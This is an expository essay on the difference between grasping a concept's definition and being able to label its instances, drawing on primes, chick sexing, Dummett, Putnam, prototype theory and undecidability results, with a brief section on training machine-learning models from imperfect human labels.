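# Understanding a concept's definition and being able to label its instances

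## What separates grasping a definition from labelling instances?

Knowing what a concept means is a different ability from knowing which things fall under it, and people often have the first without the second. A juror may understand what it means to have fired the shot without knowing whether the defendant fired it. Philosophers and mathematicians have long studied this gap. It is now also a practical problem in artificial intelligence, because people usually teach a machine a concept by showing it examples that somebody has already labelled.

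According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists treat a concept as a reusable element of thought. Anyone with the concepts of birds and of flying, for example, can combine them to think that birds fly. A definition states what it takes for something to fall under a concept. The strictest definitions list conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. An instance is a particular thing that falls under the concept, and the extension is the full set of instances. A label is a recorded judgement about whether a given case falls under the concept. A labelling procedure is anything that takes a case and returns a label, such as a glance, a calculation or a laboratory test.

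A person can mislabel instances of a concept without changing its extension, which is the set of things the concept covers. The concept of a planet covers every planet, including those nobody has seen, but a person sorting lights in the sky may mistake a star for a planet. Nobody can work out an extension from the meaning of the words alone, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* argues that if "the number of the planets" simply meant a certain number, scientists could have found that number by analysing language, but they had to look through telescopes instead. Two different definitions can also have the same extension. Every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and vice versa, but having equal sides and having equal angles are different conditions.

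### The case of 91

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. A child can learn this definition in a minute and may still be unable to tell whether 91 is prime.

The number 91 looks prime, and *Numbers that look prime but aren't* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, explains why. There are quick tricks for spotting multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 11, and most people know the small squares by heart. The smallest composite number (a whole number above 1 that is not prime) outside those groups is 91, which is 7 × 13.

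Trial division can show whether 91 is prime. If 91 is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them must be no greater than √91, about 9.5, since two factors above √91 would multiply to more than 91. So only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 need testing. 91 is odd, its digits add up to 10, and it ends in neither 0 nor 5, so 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. But 91 ÷ 7 = 13, so 91 is not prime. Dickinson College's *MA. Prime and Composite* (2022) explains that the same four tests are enough for any number below 121, which is 11².

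The online game "Is this prime?" shows players one number after another against the clock. The Aperiodical's *10 years of the "Is this prime?" game* (2026), written by the game's maker, analyses about 8.2 million recorded games, minus several hundred thousand obvious fakes. Players misjudged 57 (3 × 19) 41.5% of the times they saw it and 51 (3 × 17) 41.0%, compared with 18.2% for composites in general. 91 is one of five numbers with error rates well above the rest. Some scripted entries remain in the data, and players lose time if they stop to divide, but hardly anybody plays such a game without knowing what a prime is. The maker calls these numbers "Grothendiecky", after the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who knew the definition but, by a well-known story, once offered 57 as an example of a prime.

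The player who glances and the player who divides share a definition but use different labelling procedures. Even division is impractical for a number just under 10²⁰, because trying every possible divisor up to about ten billion would take more than 300 years at one division a second. Computers have much faster tests for primes, but a person with only a pencil couldn't label such a number. So "can label" always means being able to label certain cases with a certain amount of time and equipment.

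### Four combinations

If defining and labelling are separate abilities, a person can have both, either one, or neither.

| | Can label | Cannot label |
|---|---|---|
| **Can define** | "Has 11 siblings": count them | "Prime", for a 20-digit number and a pencil |
| **Cannot define** | "Tiger" or "chair", for nearly everybody | "Carmichael number", for someone new to the term |

Carmichael numbers show how easily a person can move from one cell to another. For any prime p, and any whole number a, the numbers aᵖ and a leave the same remainder on division by p. A Carmichael number is a composite that passes this test for every a anyway. Somebody who has just read that can define the term, and is hardly any closer to saying whether 6601 is one. (It is. It equals 7 × 23 × 41.)

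The opposite case, labelling instances well without a definition, is so common that people rarely notice it. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, asks on what basis anyone classifies a thing as a chair or a tiger, and introspection does not reveal it. Chicken sexing is the famous professional example. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females on the first day, to avoid paying to feed birds that will never lay. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking for less than half a second at a structure the size of a pinhead. The sexers learned by sorting live birds, which experts then checked, and none of those interviewed recalled seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. Sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and Horsey quotes one who said of a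 chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

The chick-sexing example proves a little less than people tend to think. The sexers knew what it is for a chick to be male. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. This labels chicks accurately, but a hatchery can't use it because it kills them. The sexers often could not say which visual cue was behind a particular decision, but the main cue turned out to be easy to state. Biederman and Shiffrar had a man who had sexed 55 million chicks circle the critical spot in 18 pictures. They noticed that the bump there is convex in males and flat or concave in females, which fitted some sexers' descriptions of males as "round" and females as "pointy". They put this contrast in an instruction sheet that takes about a minute to read. Novices who read it improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while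 five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures.

The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The set of pictures deliberately included rare and difficult types, and a sexer can gently squeeze a live bird to bring out the shape. But after reading the sheet, the novices tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that both groups relied on much the same cue.

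### Three obstacles

Someone who understands a concept's definition may still be unable to label its instances, sometimes because labelling them takes too much computation. The digits of a 20-digit number determine whether it is prime, but working it out by hand takes longer than a lifetime.

In other cases more thinking would not help, because an observation or an experiment is missing. Detectives know what a murderer is, but when a suspect had an identical twin, they sometimes could not tell which of the two was guilty until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives this example and classes it as a relative borderline case, meaning that the question has a definite answer but the people asking lack the means to reach it.

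Vagueness in the concept itself also stops people from labelling, even when they have the relevant facts. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) compares "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting is enough to check the first claim. But someone who has counted four siblings may still not know whether four is many, and there is nothing left to count. In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this uncertainty to speakers' habits of language, which never settled the case, rather than to anyone's ignorance. Philosophers call a case like this an absolute borderline case.

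Whether 91 is prime is a matter of fact, so if two people disagree about it, one of them is wrong, and dividing 91 by 7 shows which. But two people can disagree about whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall even if both know his height to the millimetre and neither has made a mistake. More computation or better measurement would not settle their disagreement. They could agree to count everyone above 185 centimetres as tall, but that would replace the concept with a similar but more precise one, and their labels would reflect the cutoff they chose.

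Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson reject this picture. They hold that "tall" has an exact boundary and that people just don't know where it is. Égré calls the view controversial because it assumes that there is always a fact about whether someone is tall. Even if the epistemicists are right, nobody has suggested a measurement that would locate the boundary, so its existence wouldn't help a labeller.

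It can be hard to tell which obstacle one has run into. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, yet "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like the same kind of riddle as "How many grains make a heap?" A single case can also combine two obstacles. Someone wondering whether Safia is tall may know neither her height nor what height counts as tall.

### Training on labels

A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on very many adjustable numbers. Égré describes how engineers train one to classify images of plants, starting with images that are already labelled. The model takes an image and returns a probability for each kind of plant. A cost function then compares those probabilities with the label, and the cost is high if the model gave the labelled kind a low probability. The training algorithm changes the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the cost, and repeats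 this over many images. No one states what makes a plant a fern during this training, so whatever the model learns about which plants count as ferns has to come from the labels.

Pigeons can learn in much the same way. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, showed birds pictures of benign or malignant breast tissue and gave them food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons. Accuracy rose from 50%, or chance, to 85% in 15 days, and the birds also scored 85% on new pictures the first time they saw them. They did worse on X-ray images of breast masses, which radiologists also find difficult. After 80 days of training they scored 71% on familiar images but only 50% on new ones, because they had memorised the pictures. Training on labels can therefore produce either memorisation or an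 ability to label new cases, and only a test on new cases can distinguish the two.

The pigeons at least had reliable labels, since the tissue pictures came from straightforward diagnosed cases and biopsies had established what each mass was. Suppose instead a person glances at 91 and wrongly labels it "prime", while the model gives "not prime" a probability of 95%. A common loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, which here is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model had made the same mistake with 95% confidence, the loss would have been −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Training reduces the loss, so here it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

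A weak supervisor is a person or model that supplies training labels for a more capable model, called the strong model. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) described humans as "weak supervisors" relative to future AI systems that might write millions of lines of code too hard for even experts to understand. The strong model could learn to copy its supervisor's errors, but researchers hope that it already has the ability in question and that even flawed labels can bring out that ability. Strong models are sometimes more accurate than the supervisors whose labels they learned from, a result called "weak-to-strong generalization". According to an explanation that *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) draws from earlier theory, the strong model inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

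Training that relies on labels is especially difficult when people can define a concept but cannot label its instances. A programmer can state exactly what it would mean for a program to delete a user's files without permission, yet be unable to tell whether a million unfamiliar lines of code will ever do it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) raises a similar objection to many existing methods, which require a weak supervisor to provide direct labels, preferences or final judgements on complete answers, all of which can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows about facts its supervisors cannot observe, addresses one version of this problem.

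Primes make it easy to see what would happen if a model learned from human guesses, although a short program could supply correct labels instead. One answer on the blog Computational Complexity describes a number as looking prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and does not appear in the multiplication tables up to 12. From 13 to 38 this rule picks out exactly the primes, but it fails at 39, which is 3 × 13. A cautious supervisor who labels only the numbers from 13 to 38 will therefore make no errors, but the labels will give the model no evidence about whether to learn "is prime" or "looks prime".

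A supervisor who keeps labelling numbers by eye past 38 does more harm than one who stops there. The mistakes will fall on numbers that look prime to people, such as 39, 51, 57 and 91, rather than at random, where they might partly cancel out. A model that has learned "looks prime to people" will therefore fit the labels better than one that has learned "prime".

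## Does understanding a concept require recognising its instances?

People who mistake 91 for a prime number usually know what a prime number is, which suggests that someone can understand a concept without being able to pick out its instances. Some philosophers have argued that the two abilities cannot be completely separated. If nobody could ever show what they took a word to mean by recognising things it applies to, it would be hard to say what their understanding of it consisted of.

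### Sense and reference

In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, which contains the way it presents that thing. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, give the example of "two plus two" and "the square root of 16", which both refer to the number four but characterise it differently. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover that they were the same object. Frege's explanation was that the two phrases have different senses.

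Frege treated whole sentences the same way. The reference of a sentence is its truth value, and its sense is the thought people grasp when they understand it. So a child who has just learned the definition of "prime" grasps the sense of "91 is prime" without knowing that the sentence refers to what Frege called "the False".

Frege also held that sense determines reference. The sense of "91 is prime", together with the facts of arithmetic, makes the sentence false. It doesn't follow that anyone who grasps the sense can tell that it is false.

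### Sense as an algorithm

Frege never defined sense exactly. In *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value* (1994), the logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposes that the sense of a sentence is an algorithm for computing its truth value, and that its reference is the value the algorithm returns. Philosophers such as Richard Montague had identified a sentence's sense with its truth values across all possible worlds. But truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so on that account two of Moschovakis's examples, "1 + 0 = 1" and "there are infinitely many primes", mean the same. They clearly don't, and Moschovakis's proposal can distinguish them because the algorithms for checking them are different.

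The third was a famous open problem when Moschovakis wrote, though mathematicians understood it perfectly well. An algorithm for it might take each whole number n and look for a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. For n = 10 the search succeeds at 11 and 13, and for n = 100 at 101 and 103. The algorithm would return "true" if the search succeeds for every n, and "false" if for some n every p fails. Nobody can carry this out, because however many values of n have succeeded, infinitely many remain, and if some n had no twin primes above it, the search for them would never end.

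Moschovakis accepts that many of his algorithms need to be effective only relative to operations he takes as given, including examining everything in an infinite domain. He argues that anyone who understands a sentence about every number must already understand "every", and that the algorithm just expresses that understanding as an instruction. In a later lecture, *English as a programming language* (Moschovakis, 2008), he describes the algorithms as abstract and "not necessarily implementable".

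Some of these algorithms would never return a value, even for a being with unlimited time. The algorithm for a sentence that denies its own truth has one step, which is to carry out that same step and return the opposite of whatever it returns. The algorithm for a sentence that affirms its own truth is similar but leaves out the reversal. Neither algorithm ever finishes, so neither sentence has a truth value, but the sentences have different senses because their instructions differ.

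This account also explains how people can compare the meanings of sentences without knowing whether they are true. Greek has a single word for the relationship between two men whose wives are sisters. A bilingual speaker who has never heard of Niarchos or Onassis can see that a Greek sentence using that word of them faithfully translates "Niarchos and Onassis married sisters", because she would check both sentences in the same way. Moschovakis proves that in one formal language with finitely many basic symbols, a procedure can always decide whether two expressions have the same sense on a given structure.

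The British philosopher Michael Dummett had already compared Frege's sense and reference to a program and its execution. On his reading, anyone who grasps the sense of a sentence has a method for finding its truth value, though it may be one that no human being could follow. Gareth Evans objected to this reading in a footnote that Moschovakis quotes, calling it "ideal verificationism". Ordinary verificationists hold that the meaning of a statement lies in how people could check it, while ideal verificationists also allow checks that are beyond human powers. Evans saw "scant evidence" that Frege held such a view.

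This point about Frege does not undermine the mathematics, but it raises the question of what the word "procedure" adds if nobody has to be able to follow the procedure. Knowing what an infinite search would have to find is hard to distinguish from knowing what would make the sentence true. Moschovakis raises the converse question of whether someone who has the method for a sentence thereby grasps its sense. A clerk could carry out trial division by rote without realising that it had anything to do with primes.

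### Dummett's argument from use

In his own theory of meaning, Dummett tied understanding to what people can recognise. He was arguing against semantic realism, which holds that understanding a sentence consists in knowing what would make it true, and that a sentence may be true or false even if nobody could ever find out which. Shahmir and HosseinKhani (2018), in *The Manifestation Challenge*, illustrate such a sentence with "Cyrus the Great smiled before his death", supposing that he died alone.

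Dummett called such sentences undecidable, meaning that speakers have no procedure that would let them recognise, in a finite time, whether the sentence is true. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for a type of question that no procedure can always answer correctly. By Dummett's standard, whether a 20-digit number is prime is decidable, since long division would eventually settle it. His argument therefore concerns only sentences that speakers cannot decide even in principle, not those that are merely infeasible to check.

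*The challenge for realism*, a chapter in a 2002 book on Dummett, sets out the argument from three premises:

1. People understand some sentences that they have no procedure for deciding.
2. If a sentence has a truth value, something about the way speakers understand it must justify its having one.
3. Speakers must be able to show their understanding of a sentence fully in the way they use it.

Realists add that every statement is either true or false, a principle called bivalence. So speakers must do something that shows they understand the sentence about Cyrus as being one or the other. With "this soup is salty", they can taste the soup and then agree or disagree, but nobody can do anything comparable for the sentence about Cyrus. Dummett concludes that understanding that sentence consists in knowing what would count as good enough evidence for asserting it, not in grasping a condition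 that might hold without anyone being able to detect it.

The realist's obvious reply is to deny that understanding must always show in what people say or do. Dummett took this requirement from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and thought that Frege had partly anticipated it by insisting that people can share senses. Dummett argued that if part of what somebody meant made no difference to anything they said or did, nobody else could discover that part. He also argued that people learn words through training in situations that teacher and pupil can both recognise, so it is unclear how they could learn from it to grasp conditions that nobody can recognise.

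Crispin Wright, who developed the argument, came to regard it as a challenge to realists rather than a refutation. As Shahmir and HosseinKhani explain, he distinguishes two sorts of ability. Someone who understands "it's raining" can gather evidence for it, infer that the street is wet, and work out what a speaker believes when they say it. Wright calls these neighbourhood abilities. The core ability is to recognise whether it is raining, and having it guarantees the others. He challenges realists to name the core ability for a sentence like the one about Cyrus.

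### Replies to Dummett

John McDowell answered in 1981 that the ability is ordinary. Competent speakers can use "John was brave" to assert that John was brave. McDowell considers it a platitude that correctly stating what a speaker asserts with a sentence also states a condition under which the sentence is true. So by making the assertion, speakers show that they know what would make it true, even if John died two years ago and left no evidence of whether he was brave.

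Wright accepts the platitude but denies that it helps the realist. He argues that it shows speakers know what would make "John was brave" true, but not that they have any conception of how John's bravery could be a fact that nobody can detect, and realists need truth of that kind. Shahmir and HosseinKhani think it is unreasonable to demand such a conception from speakers. They argue that nobody expects an ordinary speaker to have a theory about whether truth can go beyond evidence, and that Wright's own view would fail a parallel test, since ordinary speakers don't know that truth is limited by evidence either.

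McDowell's reply seems too quick as it stands, because a person can utter "John was brave" in the right tone without understanding it. To convince a listener that they understand it, the speaker would have to connect the sentence with everything else they say and do. But the abilities to make those connections are Wright's neighbourhood abilities, and people have them for the sentence about Cyrus too. They know that a servant behind a curtain could have found out whether it was true, and that if Cyrus smiled, his face moved. Wright wants one central ability that explains all the others, but it isn't obvious that there has to be one.

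Realists can also reply by accepting Dummett's claim that understanding consists in abilities to recognise things, while denying that it conflicts with realism. A chicken sexer who can establish a chick's sex by dissection has shown what he means by "male". He means the same when he says that a chick a fox ate last year was male. This account of what he understands allows that the statement may be true even if nobody can check it. To rule that out, Dummett needs a further premise about what truth is, which a theory of understanding cannot supply. A moderate realist can even stay neutral on whether there are any undetectable truths, and claim only that people understand some statements whose truth might turn out to be undetectable.

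This reply seems to me harder for Dummett to answer, because it is compatible with his account of how people show that they understand.

 Pressing the case against it means defending a view of truth itself.

Dummett's alternative also has trouble with the test he sets for realism. For mathematics, he proposed that understanding a sentence means knowing what would count as a proof of it. This looks like an ability people can show, since they are supposed to be able to tell whether something they are given is a proof, even when they can't find one themselves. In *Understanding, proofs, and compositionality*, the philosopher Peter Pagin questions whether they always can. If meaning is compositional, people work out what a sentence means from the meanings of its parts and how those parts are combined. Pagin argues that understanding a sentence in this way doesn't guarantee that they can recognise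 every proof of it.

A schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The known proof relies on elliptic curves and modular forms, which the statement doesn't mention, and the child could not tell that proof from nonsense. If understanding the theorem required being able to recognise any proof of it, very few people would understand it.

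### Elms, beeches and experts

Dummett's argument concerns what speakers can do, but an individual speaker often relies on others to recognise a concept's instances. Putnam (1973) says in *Meaning and Reference* that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, just as a botanist does.

Putnam explains this by what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need to know how to test for it, because the rest can consult them. The community as a whole knows both what makes something gold and how to recognise it, though most of its members know neither. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate,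 and he conjectures that every linguistic community has words of this kind.

The elm case is more extreme than the case of 91, because Putnam had no definition of "elm" that would have excluded beeches. Laurence and Margolis argue similarly that people can have a concept and still be badly wrong about it. Some people believe that an immaterial soul is the essence of a human being, while others believe humans are nothing but complex collections of particles. At least one side is wrong about what it takes to be human, but both have the concept, because otherwise they could not be disagreeing about the same thing.

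Who counts as an expert depends on the word. *Linguistic labor and its division* discusses the word "fruit". Botanists count tomatoes as fruits, but in 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Nix v. Hedden* that they are vegetables for import duties, because people eat them with dinner rather than as dessert. A 2001 European Union directive counts tomatoes as fruit for its own purposes, along with carrots and sweet potatoes. A grocer who had called tomatoes vegetables before the 1893 ruling would not have changed what the legal term covered, because a grocer has no authority to do so.

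Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment describes a case where no expert can label the instances either, so speakers have nobody to defer to. It is set in 1750, before chemists knew the composition of water. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water at ordinary temperatures and pressures but has a different chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam holds that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O, so an English speaker from Earth who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong.

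Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argues that people fix what "water" refers to by pointing at samples and meaning whatever is the same liquid as this. Whether something is the same liquid depends on its underlying nature, which may take any amount of research to discover, and later investigation might overturn even the most certain answer. The ways people recognise water are therefore only a means of picking out samples, not a definition of what it is to be water.

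This answer works for kinds of thing that have an underlying nature to discover. It is harder to apply to legal fruit, where a ruling helps to make the label correct. If no court or legislature had settled how the law classes avocados, there might be no fact for a lawyer to have missed. The answer also doesn't clearly support the realist against Dummett. Putnam estimated that scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference between the two liquids. Nobody in 1750 could have known the truth about water, but it was discoverable in principle, while the truth about Cyrus's last smile seems not to be.

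### Odd numbers that seem odder than others

Psychologists found the same gap by measuring how people classify things. According to the classical theory, a concept consists of necessary and sufficient conditions, so every instance should be as good as any other. In 1973 Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a fruit various things were, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Apples scored 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, in some of the results that Laurence and Margolis reproduce. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is. Many psychologists concluded that concepts like "fruit" have no definition, and that people represent them as collections of features that their instances tend to share.

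Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference by running the same experiments on concepts that clearly have definitions. They used odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure alongside fruit, vegetable, sport and vehicle. In the first experiment, people rated some examples as better than others for all eight concepts. In the second, people verified that items belonged to a category, and were faster with typical items for both kinds of concept. In the third, the researchers first asked new participants whether belonging to each category was a matter of degree. Participants said that being an odd number was not, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

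A later discussion, *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination*, describes a widely cited experiment in which participants rated 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 as much "evener" than 34 or 106. It also acknowledges that people asked an absurd question may be rating something other than evenness, such as how common a number is or how easy it is to calculate with.

So graded ratings can't prove that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that the results might fit a theory in which a concept has both a core, which makes something an instance, and an identification procedure, which people use to spot instances quickly. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent. Grey hair and knitting belong to the identification procedure, and can mislead someone who meets a 39-year-old grandmother. The researchers did not think this theory solved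 everything, and also argued that lists of features are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that educated adults sometimes misclassify numbers even when asked a sensible question, which suggests that the ratings were not only a reaction to a silly one. Some classified 798 as odd, and many said that scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, were not triangles. They made these errors without time pressure, even when they could fully state the necessary and sufficient conditions. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes another of the experiments, about a contest open only to grandmothers in which every entrant had the same chance of winning. People tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

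These failures are stranger than the failure to label 91, because checking the last digit of 798 takes no effort. Lupyan concludes that mental representations always retain some details of particular examples, and that people only approximate rules when they classify. That is a problem for the view that the core is a rule the mind stores and then executes. But it goes too far to say that people who call 798 odd don't know what an even number is. They can state the rule, and anyone who accepts it can see from 798 = 2 × 399 that "odd" was a mistake. They show their understanding in what they would accept as a correction, which is also a way of using the concept.

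Not every concept has a core that its users can state. Malt notes that natural kinds seem to have something much more like a core than artefacts do, although people often don't know the necessary and sufficient features of natural kinds. Perhaps, much as Putnam suggested, people believe that tigers, for example, share some nature and that somebody else could find out what it is.

### A definition nobody can apply

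Someone could define a day as "sneezy" if an even number of people sneezed in London that day. The definition is easy to understand, but nobody will ever know whether 3 May 1300 was sneezy. The disagreement between the positions is less about whether people understand this definition than about what follows from that understanding.

| Position | What understanding "sneezy" involves | Is there a right label for 3 May 1300? |
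|---|---|---|
| Moschovakis | Grasping an algorithm: count the sneezers and see whether the total is even | Yes, the value the algorithm would return |
| Dummett | Knowing what would count as adequate evidence | Nobody is entitled to assume so |
| McDowell | Being able to assert that a day was sneezy | There can be, even if nobody can detect it |
| Putnam | Belonging to a community whose words have their reference fixed partly by the world | Yes, if the world settles what counts as a sneeze |
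| Core and identification procedure | Having the core without a usable identification procedure | The theory is about minds and leaves this open |

Dummett's own argument starts from the premise that people understand sentences they cannot decide. The best explanation is probably that they can apply the concepts that make up those sentences. Most people can recognise a sneeze, count, and tell even from odd, and they can combine these abilities to understand "sneezy" without practice in applying it. Dummett would answer that they learned each of these abilities on cases somebody could check, and that this gives them no grasp of what it would be for an uncheckable day to be sneezy. If he is right, someone who labels 3 May 1300 "sneezy" has no warrant for the label, but may not have made the kind of mistake that someone makes by labelling 91 "prime".

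## Which concepts are easy to define and provably hard to decide?

Nobody can say whether 3 May 1300 was sneezy, because the evidence is gone. In mathematics, agreed definitions settle the answers without any observation, but some concepts are still very hard to apply. For a few of them, logicians and computer scientists have proved that no labelling procedure can be fast, or even that none can exist.

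This section covers three concepts, in increasing order of difficulty: a winning position in a board game, a program that halts, and a true statement about whole numbers. Each can be defined in a few lines. Primes are not included because computers can quickly test whether even a very large number is prime.

### Winning with best play

White wins with best play from a given chess position if one of these conditions holds:

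- Black is in checkmate.
- It is White's turn, and at least one legal move leads to a position from which White wins with best play.
- It is Black's turn, Black has a legal move, and every legal move leads to a position from which White wins with best play.

This definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because a procedure can build up the winning positions from the checkmates. It first marks every position where Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position where White can move to a marked one or Black must move to a marked one, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. There are only finitely many positions, so the marking must stop, and Black can avoid losing forever from any position still unmarked, so the question is decidable.

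The difficulty comes from the number of positions. Each square on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so an ordinary board has at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Most of these could never occur in a game, but John Tromp has estimated that about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ are legal. An n-by-n board has at most 13 to the power n² arrangements, a limit that grows very quickly as n increases.

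Fast tests for primes avoid trying every divisor, but chess has no comparable shortcut that works in general. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this in 1981 by showing that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete for chess on n × n boards, with one king a side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983.

EXPTIME is the class of question types that some algorithm can answer in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps is at most 2 raised to some fixed power of the question's length. The marking procedure puts chess in this class. "Complete" means, in addition, that a program can quickly translate any question in EXPTIME into a question about a chess position. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had already found an EXPTIME-complete game in which two players take turns changing the variables in logical formulas, so Fraenkel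 and Lichtenstein only had to construct chess positions that force the players, in effect, to play that game.

The lower bound then follows from a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that some questions in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. A polynomial-time algorithm for n × n chess would make it possible to answer those questions quickly by translating them into chess. So n × n chess has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

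NP-hardness is more familiar but weaker evidence that a problem is difficult. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a suitable route proves that a salesman can visit 500 given towns by driving less than 10,000 kilometres. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. That rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but proving that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish it. A forced win at chess has no obvious short proof that a computer could check quickly, because White needs an answer to every reply Black might make, and the win may take exponentially many moves.

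These results also depend on details of the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the chess rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, game length grows only polynomially with board size, and their lower bound no longer applies. Robson's proof uses the basic ko rule, which stops a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position. The proof doesn't carry over to versions of Go that forbid repeating any earlier position. A small change to a definition can thus change how hard the concept is to apply, even if players would hardly notice the difference.

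### Programs that halt

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, so halting is semi-decidable. But this method cannot confirm that a program runs for ever, because a program that is still running might stop a minute later. Another procedure, perhaps one that analyses the program's text, would be needed to recognise the programs that never halt, if such a procedure exists.

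In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave an argument that rules this out. In its usual modern form, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure H that takes any program and any input, and always correctly returns either "halts" or "doesn't halt".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H returns "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H returns "doesn't halt", D stops.
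3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have returned "halts", and in that case D loops for ever. If D doesn't halt, H must have returned "doesn't halt", and in that case D stops.
4. Both possibilities are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal cells record what each program does on its own text. D does the opposite in every case, so it can't be in the table, even though the table contains every program. Hartmanis and Stearns used the same idea with a time limit. Their version of D simulates P for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer, so no program that finishes much sooner can agree with D on every input.

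Turing's argument also shows how to construct a counterexample to any proposed procedure for labelling programs as halting or not. Anyone can build the D that corresponds to the procedure and obtain a particular case that the procedure gets wrong or never answers. Fixing the procedure for that case produces a new procedure, which has its own D.

In the 1950s, Henry Rice extended the result from halting to any property that depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can decide whether any given program returns a prime for every input.

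The proof turns any procedure for deciding the property into one for deciding halting. Suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. To find out whether P halts on x, write a third program that first runs P on x, throws the result away, and then behaves exactly like Q. If P halts, the third program has the property, because it computes whatever Q computes. If P runs for ever, the third program never returns anything, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether the third program has the property would therefore decide whether P halts. (If programs that never return anything do have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

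Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, or of its speed. Whether a program halts within a million steps is decidable, because anyone can run it for that many steps and check. Programmers can also avoid having to decide whether a program halts by choosing a language without unrestricted loops, in which every program halts, but they can't write some programs that other languages allow.

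### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a simple function, S(n), that no program can compute. It is based on Turing machines, which are abstract computers with a fixed number of internal states and an endless tape of cells, here each holding 0 or 1. For each combination of the machine's state and the symbol it is reading, a rule either halts the machine or determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of zeros.

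A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines. We could label any machine with n states by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Since halting is undecidable even for machines that start on an empty tape, no such program exists. Mathematicians have, however, found five individual values of S(n).

| States | Possible machines | S(n), the longest run that ends |
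|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | unknown |

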